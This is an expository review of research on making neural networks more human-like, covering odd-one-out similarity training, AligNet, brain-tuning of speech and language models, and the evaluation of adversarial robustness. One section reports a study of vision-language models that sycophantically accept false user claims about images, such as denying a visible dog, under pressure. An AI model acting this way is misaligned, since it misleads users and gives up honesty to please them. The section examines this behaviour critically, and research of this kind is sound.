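Researchers can use people's answers to find out what is wrong with a network's training images, and they can also train the network to give the same answers. One reason to use answers rather than brain recordings is that large-scale recordings of people's higher visual areas lack fine detail, as *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity* (2020) points out. A choice between pictures is a much cruder signal, but it depends on what those areas compute, and thousands of people can provide it online.

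### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that differs most from the other two. This shows which pair the person finds most alike without asking them to rate similarity with a number. The third picture provides context. A dog and a cat go together as animals if the third picture is a truck, but the dog may go with a wolf if one replaces the truck. According to *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), varying the third picture helps to show what makes two objects similar across many contexts.

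Much of the research uses people's choices about pictures from THINGS, a database of everyday objects. The collection contains 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people about 1,854 pictures. These pictures can form about 1.06 billion sets of three, so the choices cover less than 0.5% of these sets, and a model has to generalise to the rest.

To learn from the choices, a model first calculates the similarity S of each pair of pictures from its representations. A softmax then turns the three similarities into probabilities. The probability that a person finds pictures i and j most alike is:

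p(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

Suppose S is 2 for the dog and cat, 1 for the dog and truck, and 0 for the cat and truck. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The model gives a probability of 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67, that a person will pair the dog with the cat and pick the truck as the odd one out. The other two pairs get 0.24 and 0.09.

The training loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the pair the person chose. The loss is 0.41 if the person picks the truck, but 2.41 if the person picks the dog, to which the model gave a low probability. Training on many choices pulls together the pictures that people pair and pushes the others apart.

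People often disagree about these choices, so no model can match them all. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) estimates the noise ceiling at 67.8%, which is how often one person's choice matched the majority of 29 others. Guessing would give 33.3%. The formula also assumes that similarity is the same in both directions, but *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations* found that people's judgements of two pictures can depend on which one they compare to the other.

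### Rearranging what a network already represents

Ordinary training does little to control how a network arranges its categories. To classify ImageNet photographs, a network has to separate tabby cats from everything else, but it doesn't have to place them nearer to other cats than to raccoons. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, tried to correct the arrangement without retraining the network. They applied a linear transformation to each image's representation x:

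x′ = Wx + b

The matrix W and the vector b are fitted to the THINGS choices. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) had already used a similar transformation to predict choices about pictures left out of the fitting.

For example, suppose a network has one feature for "animal" and another for "green", and represents a lizard as (1, 3), a leaf as (0, 3) and a dog as (1, 0). If we measure similarity by multiplying matching entries and adding the products, the lizard and leaf score 9, while the lizard and dog score 1, so the dog is the odd one out. If W triples the first feature and divides the second by three, the vectors become (3, 1), (0, 1) and (3, 0). Now the lizard and dog score 9 and the lizard and leaf score 1, so the odd one out is the leaf, which is probably the answer most people would give.

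But if W removed the second feature completely, the network could no longer tell a green lizard from a brown one. Muttenthaler and colleagues faced a similar problem. Contributors to THINGS mostly compared unrelated objects, so their choices concern broad categories such as animals and vehicles. A "naive" transformation fitted only to these choices can therefore lose finer distinctions.

They therefore designed a second version, gLocal, with this loss:

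L = (1 − α) × L_global + α × L_local + λ‖W − cI‖²

L_global is the odd-one-out loss. L_local penalises changes in which images are close neighbours, and α sets the balance between the two. The last term, weighted by λ, keeps W close to cI, a matrix that only rescales the representation.

The table shows the results for a version of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. "Few-shot accuracy" is the average accuracy on new classification tasks after training on five labelled examples per category. The anomaly score measures how reliably the representation separates unfamiliar kinds of object from familiar ones.

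| Representation | Agreement with human choices | Few-shot accuracy | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7% | 67.7% | 90.2% |
| Naive transformation | 60.1% | 47.6% | 92.8% |
| gLocal transformation | 60.1% | 69.9% | 95.2% |

The naive and gLocal transformations made the model agree with people equally well, but the naive one lowered few-shot accuracy by 20 points. Only 12.2% of ImageNet test images kept the same nearest neighbour under the naive transformation, compared with 76.3% under gLocal. Agreement with people is therefore a poor guide to how useful a representation is, because the test choices may not measure what the training removed.

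The benefit was largest for broad categories. On one test with 13 broad groups of objects, where the training and test images showed different members of each group, gLocal raised CLIP's accuracy from 65.3% to 71.9%. On the 100 narrower categories of CIFAR-100, it slightly lowered the accuracy of two of the four CLIP models. Networks trained only on ImageNet improved on the broad groups but hardly at all on the other tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these networks don't represent some of the concepts people use, in which case no linear transformation could recover them.

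As a control, training the transformation on choices that always contradicted the human ones either changed nothing or made the model substantially worse, so the benefit depended on what people had chosen.

### AligNet

A linear transformation can only reweight and mix the features that a network already has. Retraining the network could change the features themselves, but 1,854 pictures are very few for that. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in 2025, used a model fitted to human choices to label many more images. Their method, AligNet, has three steps:

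- **Fit a teacher.** They fitted a linear transformation of a large SigLIP model to the THINGS data. Instead of single choices, they used estimates of how likely people were to make each choice. The teacher's agreement with human choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.
- **Label new images.** They sorted the ImageNet photographs into clusters using the teacher's representations, and drew 10 million sets of three, with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. The teacher gave each set three probabilities, one for each pair. Using more sets brought no further improvement.
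- **Train the students.** They fine-tuned existing vision networks to produce the same probabilities as the teacher, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The student learns more from the teacher's probabilities than it would from a single choice. If the teacher gives 0.67 for the truck, 0.24 for the cat and 0.09 for the dog, the student learns that people will probably pick the truck, and that they are more likely to pick the cat than the dog.

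To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected Levels, a new dataset of odd-one-out choices from 473 people. Each set showed three objects from different categories, three from the same category, or two from one category and one from another. The table gives the range of scores across seven students and the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that handles images and text.

| Pictures shown | Students before AligNet | Students after AligNet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agreement between people |
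|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three categories | 35.5–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.3% | 61.9% |
| One category | 40.8–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 61.3% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | 93.1–94.2% | 89.9% | 89.2% |

The largest gains came when all three objects belonged to different categories. Before this training, some students did little better than guessing on these sets, perhaps because classification never requires a network to decide whether a dog is more like a fish or a truck. The trained students could score higher than the rate at which people agreed with each other because the test compared them with the majority choice, and individuals often choose differently from the majority.

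The students' uncertainty also became more human-like. When the three pictures came from different categories, the correlation between a student's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

More natural training data did not have the same effect. Researchers designed ecoset, the photograph collection Lu and colleagues used for their developmental diet, to make networks more human-like. On Levels, networks trained on ecoset agreed with people more than the same architectures trained on ImageNet in six of 12 comparisons and less in the other six.

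### What AligNet improved and what it did not

AligNet also helped the students learn new tasks. When they had only one labelled example per category, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. They also did better on BREEDS, a set of tests in which the training and test images show different types from the same category, so a network might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles.

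On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average and by up to 9.5. Although researchers call these photographs natural adversarial examples, they test a network's accuracy on out-of-distribution images, not its resistance to attack.

AligNet helped less with damaged images. Average accuracy rose by 1.8 points on the common corruptions in ImageNet-C and by 1.4 points on drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of objects, but the SigLIP students became slightly worse at both. A newer model, SigLIP 2, gained almost nothing on the out-of-distribution versions of ImageNet and sometimes lost accuracy. These weak results make sense because people had judged clear pictures of whole objects, and their choices contain little information about how to recognise objects despite noise or blur. One student also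 became worse at judging the similarity of distorted image patches.

Muttenthaler and colleagues report that AligNet makes networks about as robust as adversarial training does. That isn't a high standard on the tests they use. In the survey they use for comparison, adversarial training scores 8.8% on ImageNet-A, while an ordinary network scores 11.3%. None of the tests involves an attack, which is what adversarial training is meant to defend against.

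A student might also improve by copying a stronger network. To check this, the researchers trained students on a SigLIP teacher that had not been fitted to human choices. Studies of brain-trained networks need the same kind of control when the digital twin uses a core taken from another model. The table shows agreement with the THINGS choices.

| Student | Before training | Teacher without human data | Full AligNet |
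|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | 34.9% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| SigLIP, smaller version | 43.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 51.2% | 49.5% | 62.1% |

The unfitted teacher produced about half of the gain for the ImageNet classifier but only a sixth for SigLIP, and it made DINOv2 slightly worse. The human choices clearly matter for agreement with people. It is less certain how much they contribute to the practical gains, but there is some evidence that they do. The SigLIP model that had served as the teacher also improved on BREEDS after AligNet training, even though it had no stronger network to copy.

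Human similarity judgements can't replace ordinary training, however. A network trained from scratch on AligNet did almost as well as the other students on THINGS and on some of the BREEDS tests. But with one example per category, it was about 27% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size.

### Larger models and models that use language

Larger networks are not necessarily more human-like. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) reports that larger models, longer training and stronger data augmentation all reduced agreement with human perception of distorted images. Before AligNet training, the largest ImageNet classifier also agreed with people less than the smallest did (34.8% against 39.3% on THINGS), but afterwards it agreed slightly more (60.8% against 59.4%). The larger network could evidently represent what people see as similar, but its original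 training had not led it to do so.

Learning from language helps somewhat. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the majority on Levels about as often as one person matches others, but less often than most of the AligNet students, which are far smaller. Google has since released several newer models, so the gap may have closed. The best frontier models of 2026 made human-like errors on the visual grouping task described earlier, but that task requires a different skill from judging which objects are alike.

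A model with human-like similarities may also be easier for people to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares large vision models and finds that those whose broad similarities match people's tend to have more interpretable features. It finds no significant link between interpretability and using the same parts of an image as people do. However, the reported statistics imply that it compared only about six models, so it could have missed even a fairly strong link.

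### Why a little alignment may be worse than none

Making a network's similarities more human-like may not help it learn at every step. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) use information theory to predict a U-shaped relationship, in which highly aligned and highly misaligned models both learn well from a few examples and those in between do worst. Their tests on 491 vision models showed the same pattern.

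A simpler case shows how such a curve can arise. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about which of two pairs is more alike. If it always agrees with people, each answer provides one bit of information about what people think. If it always disagrees, we can reverse its answers and still get one bit. At 90% or 10% agreement, each answer provides about 0.53 bits, and at 50% it provides none.

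Sucholutsky and Griffiths also found that highly aligned models were more robust to natural adversarial images and to changes in the type of image. They conclude that human alignment is often sufficient for robustness and good generalisation, but not necessary. This fits the earlier finding that some models beat people on distorted images but make quite different errors.

The U-shape comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't show that a network will get worse partway through training on human judgements. The networks at the two ends may differ from the rest in size, data or architecture. The AligNet results are better evidence about the effects of training because they compare the same network before and after. Still, an engineer who adds a small similarity penalty and sees no benefit should try a larger one before giving up.

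The kind of similarity used in training matters as well as the amount. DreamSim (Fu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes vision models on people's judgements of how similar two images look. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), Sundaram and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained in this way are better at counting objects, finding other pictures of a particular object, and dividing an image into parts. These tasks depend on layout and appearance, whereas THINGS choices mostly concern what kind of thing an object is. A mismatch between the judgements and the task can do harm, as when the naive transformation learned people's broad categories at the expense of details that the new tasks needed.

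### Training on the spread of human labels

People don't always agree about which category an image belongs to, and models can be trained on that disagreement too. Most datasets discard it and keep only one label per image. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR10H, a dataset that records this disagreement. It contains about 51 answers for each of the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are small and often hard to make out, collected from 2,571 people.

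They trained networks to predict the share of people who chose each category, using this loss:

L = −Σ p_human(c) × log p_model(c)

The sum covers the ten categories c. Suppose that 90% of people call an image a cat and 10% call it a dog. Network A gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and "dog" 0.001, while network B gives 0.9 and 0.1. With the single label "cat", A has a loss of 0.01 and B has a loss of 0.11, so training favours A. With the human shares as the label, A's loss is 0.70 and B's is 0.33, so training favours B, whose probabilities reflect the cat's slight resemblance to a dog.

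Peterson and colleagues trained eight CNN architectures on either the share of people who chose each category for an image or a single label per image. Training on the human shares raised average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images from 83.5% to 84.5%. On ImageNet photographs of related objects, such as a zebra labelled "horse", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The networks trained on human shares were also much less confident when they were wrong, and only slightly less confident when they were right.

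Training on averages for each category gave some of the same benefit. In this control, every cat image, for example, received the same shares, averaged over all the cats. On new images chosen to resemble CIFAR-10, the VGG network had a loss (lower is better) of 0.62 with single labels, 0.51 with the category averages and 0.49 with the shares for each image. PyramidNet, another network, did slightly better with the category averages (0.32) than with the shares for each image (0.35). An engineer might therefore get much of the benefit just by finding out which categories people tend to confuse.

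The results under attack were weak. Under FGSM, a single-step attack, with a budget of 4/255, the networks trained on human shares averaged 24.5% accuracy, compared with 20.8% for those trained on single labels. Accuracy rose in five of the eight architectures, fell in two and stayed the same in one. The loss under attack roughly halved, but a network can lower its loss by being less confident in its wrong answers, without getting more answers right.

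The stronger projected gradient descent attack reduced accuracy to 0% for networks trained on single labels and 1% for those trained on the shares of people who chose each label. Training on these shares makes a network's confidence more sensible, but gives almost no protection against a strong attack.

### Training a network to use the regions people use

People can also mark the parts of a picture they rely on to recognise an object. A network might recognise a dog partly from the grass around it, while a person would point to its head. The ClickMe and Clicktionary datasets contain maps of the regions people consider important in nearly 200,000 ImageNet photographs.

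In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022), Fel, Linsley, Serre and colleagues compared these maps with the regions that networks rely on. More accurate networks agreed with people less, both in the two datasets and in the researchers' own experiments with people. They introduced the "neural harmonizer", which trains a network to both classify images and match the human maps. The harmonised networks agreed with people more than any other network they tested, and *Human-Aligned Image Models* describes the method as preserving accuracy.

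A simplified version of the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between people's weights and the network's. If people give the dog's head a weight of 0.8, its body 0.2 and the grass 0, while the network gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.36 + 0 + 0.36, or 0.72. If training changes the network's weights to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.02. Training on the label "dog" alone could not have produced this change if the grass predicted the label just as well.

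Training a network on maps of where people look for features should make it harder to fool by changing the background. But *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies* separates where people look for features from how they combine them into a decision, and the maps describe only the first. An attacker could still alter the fine texture on a dog's head, which the harmonised network relies on. Human maps therefore seem more promising against misleading backgrounds than against attacks that can change every pixel.

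### Whose judgements, and what they cost

These datasets record the judgements of the people who took part. The participants in Levels came from a website for paid studies, spoke fluent English and were between 18 and 50, with an average age of about 32. Peterson and colleagues recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. A botanist and a cook might disagree about which of a tomato, a strawberry and a carrot is the odd one out, and a network trained on the average of their answers learns neither view. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that representations may differ between individuals and cultures, and that copying human judgement can also copy its flaws.

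AligNet improved agreement with people's ratings of animals and cars, but did not clearly improve it for fruit, furniture or vegetables. The researchers suspect this is because the THINGS dataset contains fewer pictures of those objects.

Human judgements are cheap compared with brain recordings. Peterson and colleagues paid each person $1.50 for about 15 minutes, so more than half a million labels cost under $4,000, excluding fees. Participants in Levels received £7.70 for 330 choices, or about 2.3 pence each. At that rate, the 4.7 million choices in THINGS would cost about £110,000. That is expensive compared with ordinary labels, but collecting the judgements requires no surgery, scanner or animals, and other researchers can reuse the data with any network. A good digital twin of macaque V4 might take 26 hours of recording from the same neurons.

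Brain recordings have mainly helped networks withstand noise and very small attacks, while similarity judgements have mostly helped them learn from few examples and recognise unfamiliar members of a category. Similarity judgements are therefore the better choice for an engineer with those last two problems, especially since AligNet's trained models and its 10 million labelled sets are freely available. Neither kind of data has come close to replacing adversarial training as a defence against attacks.

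## Tuning speech and language models on brain recordings

Researchers have also trained speech and language models on brain recordings, mostly to improve how the models represent meaning rather than to make them robust. Speech models tend to represent words by how they sound, so a model may place "divine" nearer to "divide" than to "god". In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) tried to correct this by training speech models to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories, a method they call brain-tuning.

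### How brain-tuning works

Brain-tuning starts with a model that has already learned from a large amount of speech, and continues its training on a small amount of brain data:

- A person listens to stories in an fMRI scanner, which takes an image of the brain about every two seconds.
- The model receives the same audio. Because fMRI lags behind neural activity, the researchers match each image with sound from up to ten seconds earlier. An image taken 60 seconds into a story, for example, goes with what the person heard from the 50th second on.
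- A readout averages the model's outputs and predicts the activity of each voxel as a weighted sum of them.
- The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded activity. Backpropagation uses it to adjust both the readout and the model's main layers, while the first layers, which turn the sound wave into basic features, stay fixed.

The researchers then test the tuned model on other tasks, using a new readout for each. Most of the vision networks described earlier kept training on image classification while they learned from brain data. In this tuning, brain activity is the only target, so the model could forget some of what it knew.

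### The first results with speech

Moussa and colleagues used fMRI recordings from eight people who each heard 27 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a storytelling programme. This gave 6.4 hours of audio and 11,543 brain images per person. Because fMRI is noisy, they kept only the 30,000 to 50,000 voxels per person that responded most consistently when a story was repeated. For each person, they tuned separate copies of Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the part of Whisper that processes sound, each with about 90 million parameters.

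On a story left out of training, the tuned versions of Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT predicted activity in the brain's language areas about 30% better than the originals. Whisper did not improve significantly, and tuning did not improve any model's predictions for the primary auditory cortex, which handles simpler features of sound.

The researchers also measured how much of this predictive power came from simple features of speech, such as the loudness of each pitch or the movements of the tongue:

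R = 100 × (B − B′) / B

B is how well the model predicts the brain recordings, and B′ is how well it predicts them after the researchers remove the part of its representation that the simple feature can explain. If B is 0.4 and B′ is 0.1, R is 75%, so the simple feature explains most of the match. Brain-tuning lowered R in the language areas for all three models, including Whisper.

The tuned models also did better on five of six practical tasks. On the sixth, recognising emotions, one model improved slightly and two got slightly worse. The largest gains were in detecting which of 39 speech sounds a clip contained and in telling apart three types of sentence that linguists had written or chosen for their mix of sounds.

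Moussa and colleagues count these two tasks as semantic because training on features from a text model also helped with them. This argument is weak because a text model could help by making likely words, and therefore likely sounds, easier to guess. A clearer test of meaning was matching a request such as "Wake me up at eight o'clock" with one of 46 actions, here setting an alarm. The tuned models also improved on this test, but by less.

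The study shows that brain data can improve a speech model. Brain data also made some vision networks more robust to noise, but the study does not show this for speech models, because none of its six tasks used deliberately corrupted or adversarial audio.

### Whether the speech gains need a brain

The study used controls similar to those in the vision studies. The table compares each control with the original and brain-tuned models on the practical tasks.

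| Training target | Result |
|---|---|
| Brain images matched with the wrong audio | Generally worse than the original model |
| More training on the story audio alone | About the same as the original |
| Features of a larger speech model | As good as the original or better, but generally worse than brain-tuning |
| Features of Llama 2, a text model | Slightly better than brain-tuning on the two tasks where brain-tuning helped most |

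The first two controls show that the gain did not come from training on more speech, and that the brain images had to match the audio. But mismatched images harmed performance, as they sometimes do in vision models, so comparing against them exaggerates the benefit of the matched images.

The result for Llama 2 matters more to an engineer. Like the pixel similarities that replaced recordings from mouse V1, the Llama 2 control gives much of the same benefit without brain recordings. The researchers tested it on the tasks only with Wav2vec 2.0, and it needed more passes through the data than brain-tuning did.

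In *BrainWavLM*, Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) found a small advantage for real brain data, measured by how well the model predicted brain activity rather than by practical tasks. They tuned a speech model called WavLM on brain recordings from three people, who each listened to 17.8 to 19.7 hours of stories. The model's predictions of brain activity improved by 12.5% on average, compared with 11.1% after tuning on features from a 33-billion-parameter text model. The recordings may therefore contain something that the text model lacks, but a difference of 1.4 percentage points among three people is weak evidence.

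They also found that the choice of voxels matters. Tuning on the whole cortex made predictions worse in parts of the auditory cortex, probably because the auditory cortex contributes fewer than 3,000 of the more than 80,000 voxels and so has little influence on the loss. When they tuned on the auditory cortex alone, predictions there were better, and the model kept most of its gain elsewhere (11% instead of 13%).

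### Using several people at once

Brains differ in size and shape, so a model tuned on one person may learn that person's peculiarities. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025) mapped three people's recordings onto a common brain surface and tuned one model on all of them. Each person had heard about 16 hours of stories. For each clip, the model learned to predict the three people's responses one after another. This worked better than averaging the responses first, perhaps because averaging removes useful differences between people.

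The joint model predicted brain activity up to 50% better than the original. For a new person, it needed about a fifth as much recording to match the original model's best predictions. It also improved predictions for 16 people in a different dataset, who had listened to a story not used in training.

The joint model's practical gains were less impressive. The researchers tested it only on the two tasks involving speech sounds and sentence types. It never did worse than the original model on either task, and it improved as they added brain data. Yet even with all the recordings, it only matched a model tuned on Llama 2's features.

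Tuning also changes where a model keeps information. Ordinary speech models represent meaning best in their middle layers and poorly in their last ones. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025), also by Moussa and Toneva, reports that after brain-tuning the last layers perform best on complex tasks, while the first layers still specialise in sound. This progression is closer to the order in which the brain processes speech.

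*Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) finds that tuning on fMRI also improves prediction of recordings from electrodes placed directly on the surface of the brain, which follow activity far more quickly. The models therefore learn more than quirks of fMRI. The result again concerns predicting brain activity, and does not show that a model understands language better.

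### Text models

The idea was first tried on text models. *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe, 2019) tuned BERT, an early language model, on recordings from people reading a chapter of a book. The recordings came from fMRI and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. The tuning did not harm BERT's performance on standard language tasks, but it was unclear whether it helped. *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models* (Negi, Oota and colleagues, 2025) has since used recordings from bilingual readers to test whether the benefits extend to several languages.

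Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, approached the question from the other side and made models less brain-like. They used BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with fMRI from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six who read 11 stories. The training loss was:

L = 0.1 × L_language + 10 × L_brain

L_language keeps the model good at predicting words. L_brain trains a readout to predict brain activity, but the researchers reverse the error signal from L_brain before it reaches the model, so the model learns to remove the information the readout uses.

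The control for this "misaligned" model received the same treatment, but with the brain images in the wrong order. On more than 200 datasets that test grammar, meaning and other aspects of language, the control outperformed the misaligned model significantly more often than the reverse. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama, but for GPT-2 it fell just short of significance on one set of recordings and was inconsistent on the other.

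Merlin and Toneva conclude that a model needs to resemble the brain to be good at language. A simpler explanation for their result is that the brain areas they used respond to the meaning and structure of sentences, so removing the information a model shares with those areas also removes some of what it has learned about language. Removing any other signal that depends on meaning, such as the features of another language model, might harm its language ability just as much.

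They also tuned models towards the brain, and these beat the control in every combination of model and recordings. But only the control had been trained with a reversed error signal, so the two differed in more than whether the brain images matched the text. The original model, without any tuning, is a better comparison. The tuned models beat it in most combinations, but the original did better in some.

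### Brain-like vision and sycophancy

Models that answer questions about pictures are less sycophantic if their visual representations resemble early visual cortex, according to *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026). A sycophantic model agrees with the user against the evidence, for instance by accepting that there is no dog in a photograph of a dog.

The study tested 12 freely available models with between 256 million and 10 billion parameters. It measured brain-likeness by how well the output of each model's vision component predicted fMRI responses from eight people looking at photographs. Each model was then given 6,400 false claims about pictures. If the model disagreed, a second message put more pressure on it, for example by citing invented statistics or an expert.

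The correlation between sycophancy and similarity to the whole visual cortex was weak and not significant (r = −0.255). For the early visual areas it was −0.441, so similarity to these areas accounts for about 19% of the variation in sycophancy between models. A one-tailed test gave p = 0.071, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Shah and colleagues rely on a resampling method that puts the correlation between −0.740 and −0.031, which just excludes zero. A standard calculation for 12 models gives a range of about −0.81 to 0.18, which includes zero.

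The correlation was stronger for claims that a visible object was absent (r = −0.597, p = 0.040). But this was the only one of 30 combinations of brain area and type of claim with a p-value below 0.05, and one or two would fall below it by chance if the tests were independent. The correlation was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

Individual models show how loose the relationship is:

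| Model | Match to early visual cortex | Agreed at once | Agreed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.362 | 13.4% | 73.1% |
| SmolVLM-500M | 0.350 | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.340 | 7.8% | 8.5% |
| SmolVLM-256M | 0.329 | 88.6% | 98.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.316 | 4.5% | 42.2% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 0.273 | 82.3% | 99.5% |

Qwen2-VL-2B had the most brain-like early vision of the 12 models, yet it gave sycophantic responses far more often than its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The models also differ in their language components and in how developers trained them to respond to users, and either difference could affect sycophancy much more than vision does.

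The main test cannot distinguish sycophancy from a habit of always giving the same answer, because every claim was false. A model that always agreed would look completely sycophantic and one that always disagreed would look perfectly resistant, even if neither used the image. SmolVLM-500M initially rejected all the claims, and three other models each initially agreed with exactly 80.7% of them, which suggests that some answers depended little on the image. Including true claims in the test would reveal such habits.

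Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their study is correlational, so it does not show that making a model's vision more brain-like would reduce its sycophancy. To test this, researchers would have to tune one copy of the model on recordings from early visual cortex and a control copy on mismatched recordings, then compare the two. Shah and colleagues suggest a similar experiment, without the control, as the next step.

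### Large language models and the amount of brain data

The evidence for brain-tuning comes from small models. Most of the speech models had about 90 million parameters, and the largest text model that Merlin and Toneva tuned had about a billion, far fewer than the models behind today's leading chatbots have. Merlin and Toneva mention the hope that brain-like language models will be safer, but they tested knowledge of language, not safety. No one yet knows whether brain-tuning would make a large current model more capable, more honest or harder to manipulate.

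Brain-tuning may help larger models less. When Moussa and colleagues used larger speech models with the same amount of brain data, the gains on practical tasks shrank. Brain-tuning brought the small version of HuBERT close to a version with 320 million parameters, so larger models may already learn part of what it adds. The gains also shrank with less brain data, so more recordings might help larger models too.

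But recordings accumulate slowly. The 6.4 hours of stories equal less than 0.7% of the 960 hours of audio that Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were first trained on, and about 0.001% of Whisper's 680,000 hours. Larger datasets are appearing, and *A Roadmap for MEG Foundation Models* (2026) cites one with 100 hours of MEG. At 150 words a minute, 100 hours of speech would contain about 900,000 words, while large language models typically train on trillions.

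Recording an hour of brain data also takes an hour of somebody's time in a scanner. One scanner running eight hours every day would take about 233 years to record responses to as much audio as Whisper was trained on. A text model such as Llama 2 can provide training targets for any speech that has a transcript, without a scanner.

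## Measuring robustness against attacks and ordinary defences

Studies of brain-inspired networks have used very different attacks, many of them weak. An attack can prove that a network fails, but withstanding one doesn't prove that it is safe. If a network still classifies 50% of images correctly under one attack, its true accuracy against image changes of the same allowed size is at most 50%, and a better attack might reduce the measured accuracy to zero.

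### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Before AutoAttack, most researchers tested defences with projected gradient descent (PGD). Its result depends on settings such as the size of its many small steps, so a poor choice could make a weak defence look strong. AutoAttack fixes these settings in advance and combines four attacks:

- APGD-CE follows the gradient of the ordinary classification loss. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
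- APGD-DLR does the same with a different loss, which still works when a network is extremely confident.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error.

An image counts as correct only if the network withstands all four.

The second loss deals with a simple way in which gradients can vanish. Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat scores of 10 for "cat", 8 for "dog" and 4 for "truck", which translates into a probability of 0.88 for "cat". Multiplying all the scores by 100 never changes the network's answer, but it pushes the probability so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the ordinary loss is then zero, and APGD-CE has nothing to follow. The DLR loss avoids this by dividing one difference between scores by another:

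DLR = −(z_correct − z_rival) / (z_1 − z_3)

Here z_correct is the score of the correct category, z_rival is the highest score of any other category, and z_1 and z_3 are the highest and third-highest scores. The cat picture gives −(10 − 8) / (10 − 4), or −0.33, both before and after the multiplication.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* reports how 49 published models did against each attack. The table shows the accuracy of three of them on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255.

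| Attack | Adversarially trained network | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 44.8% | 89.5% | 40.0% |
| APGD-DLR | 44.3% | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| FAB | 44.8% | 0.0% | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | 53.1% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| All four combined | 44.0% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| Originally reported | 47.0% | 31.4% | 52.4% |

On the adversarially trained network, the three attacks that use gradients lowered accuracy more than Square Attack, which does not use them. This is expected, because gradients give an attack more information. Defence B shows why a test also needs an attack without gradients. FAB did not lower its accuracy at all, while Square Attack cut it to 20.4%.

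Under AutoAttack, 48 of the 49 models had lower accuracy than their original papers reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight of those.

### How a network hides its gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can hide the gradients an attack needs.

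One way to block gradient-based attacks is to include a step with no useful slope, such as rounding. Suppose a network rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth, and a pixel has a brightness of 0.52. Raising it to 0.53 changes nothing, because both values round to 0.5, so the gradient is zero. But an attack with a budget of 8/255 can raise the pixel to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6. A harmful change may therefore exist within the budget even when the gradient is zero.

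Noise hides the gradient by making each measurement of it unreliable, but averaging many measurements can recover it. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the loss with a slope of 0.1, and each measurement of the slope includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single measurement has the wrong sign 46% of the time, but the average of 400 measurements has the wrong sign only about 2% of the time.

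Gradients can also shrink almost to zero or become extremely large when a defence passes the image through a very long chain of computations.

None of these makes a network robust, because an evaluator can average over the noise or use a smooth approximation of the rounding step. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and they defeated six of these completely and one partly. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on hidden gradients.

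Hidden gradients often leave traces in the results. These invented figures compare a network that hides its gradients with one that has had adversarial training:

| Test | Hidden gradients | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 92% | 86% |
| One gradient step, budget 8/255 | 68% | 57% |
| Many gradient steps, budget 8/255 | 74% | 50% |
| Many gradient steps, no limit | 41% | 0% |
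| Search without gradients, budget 8/255 | 9% | 56% |
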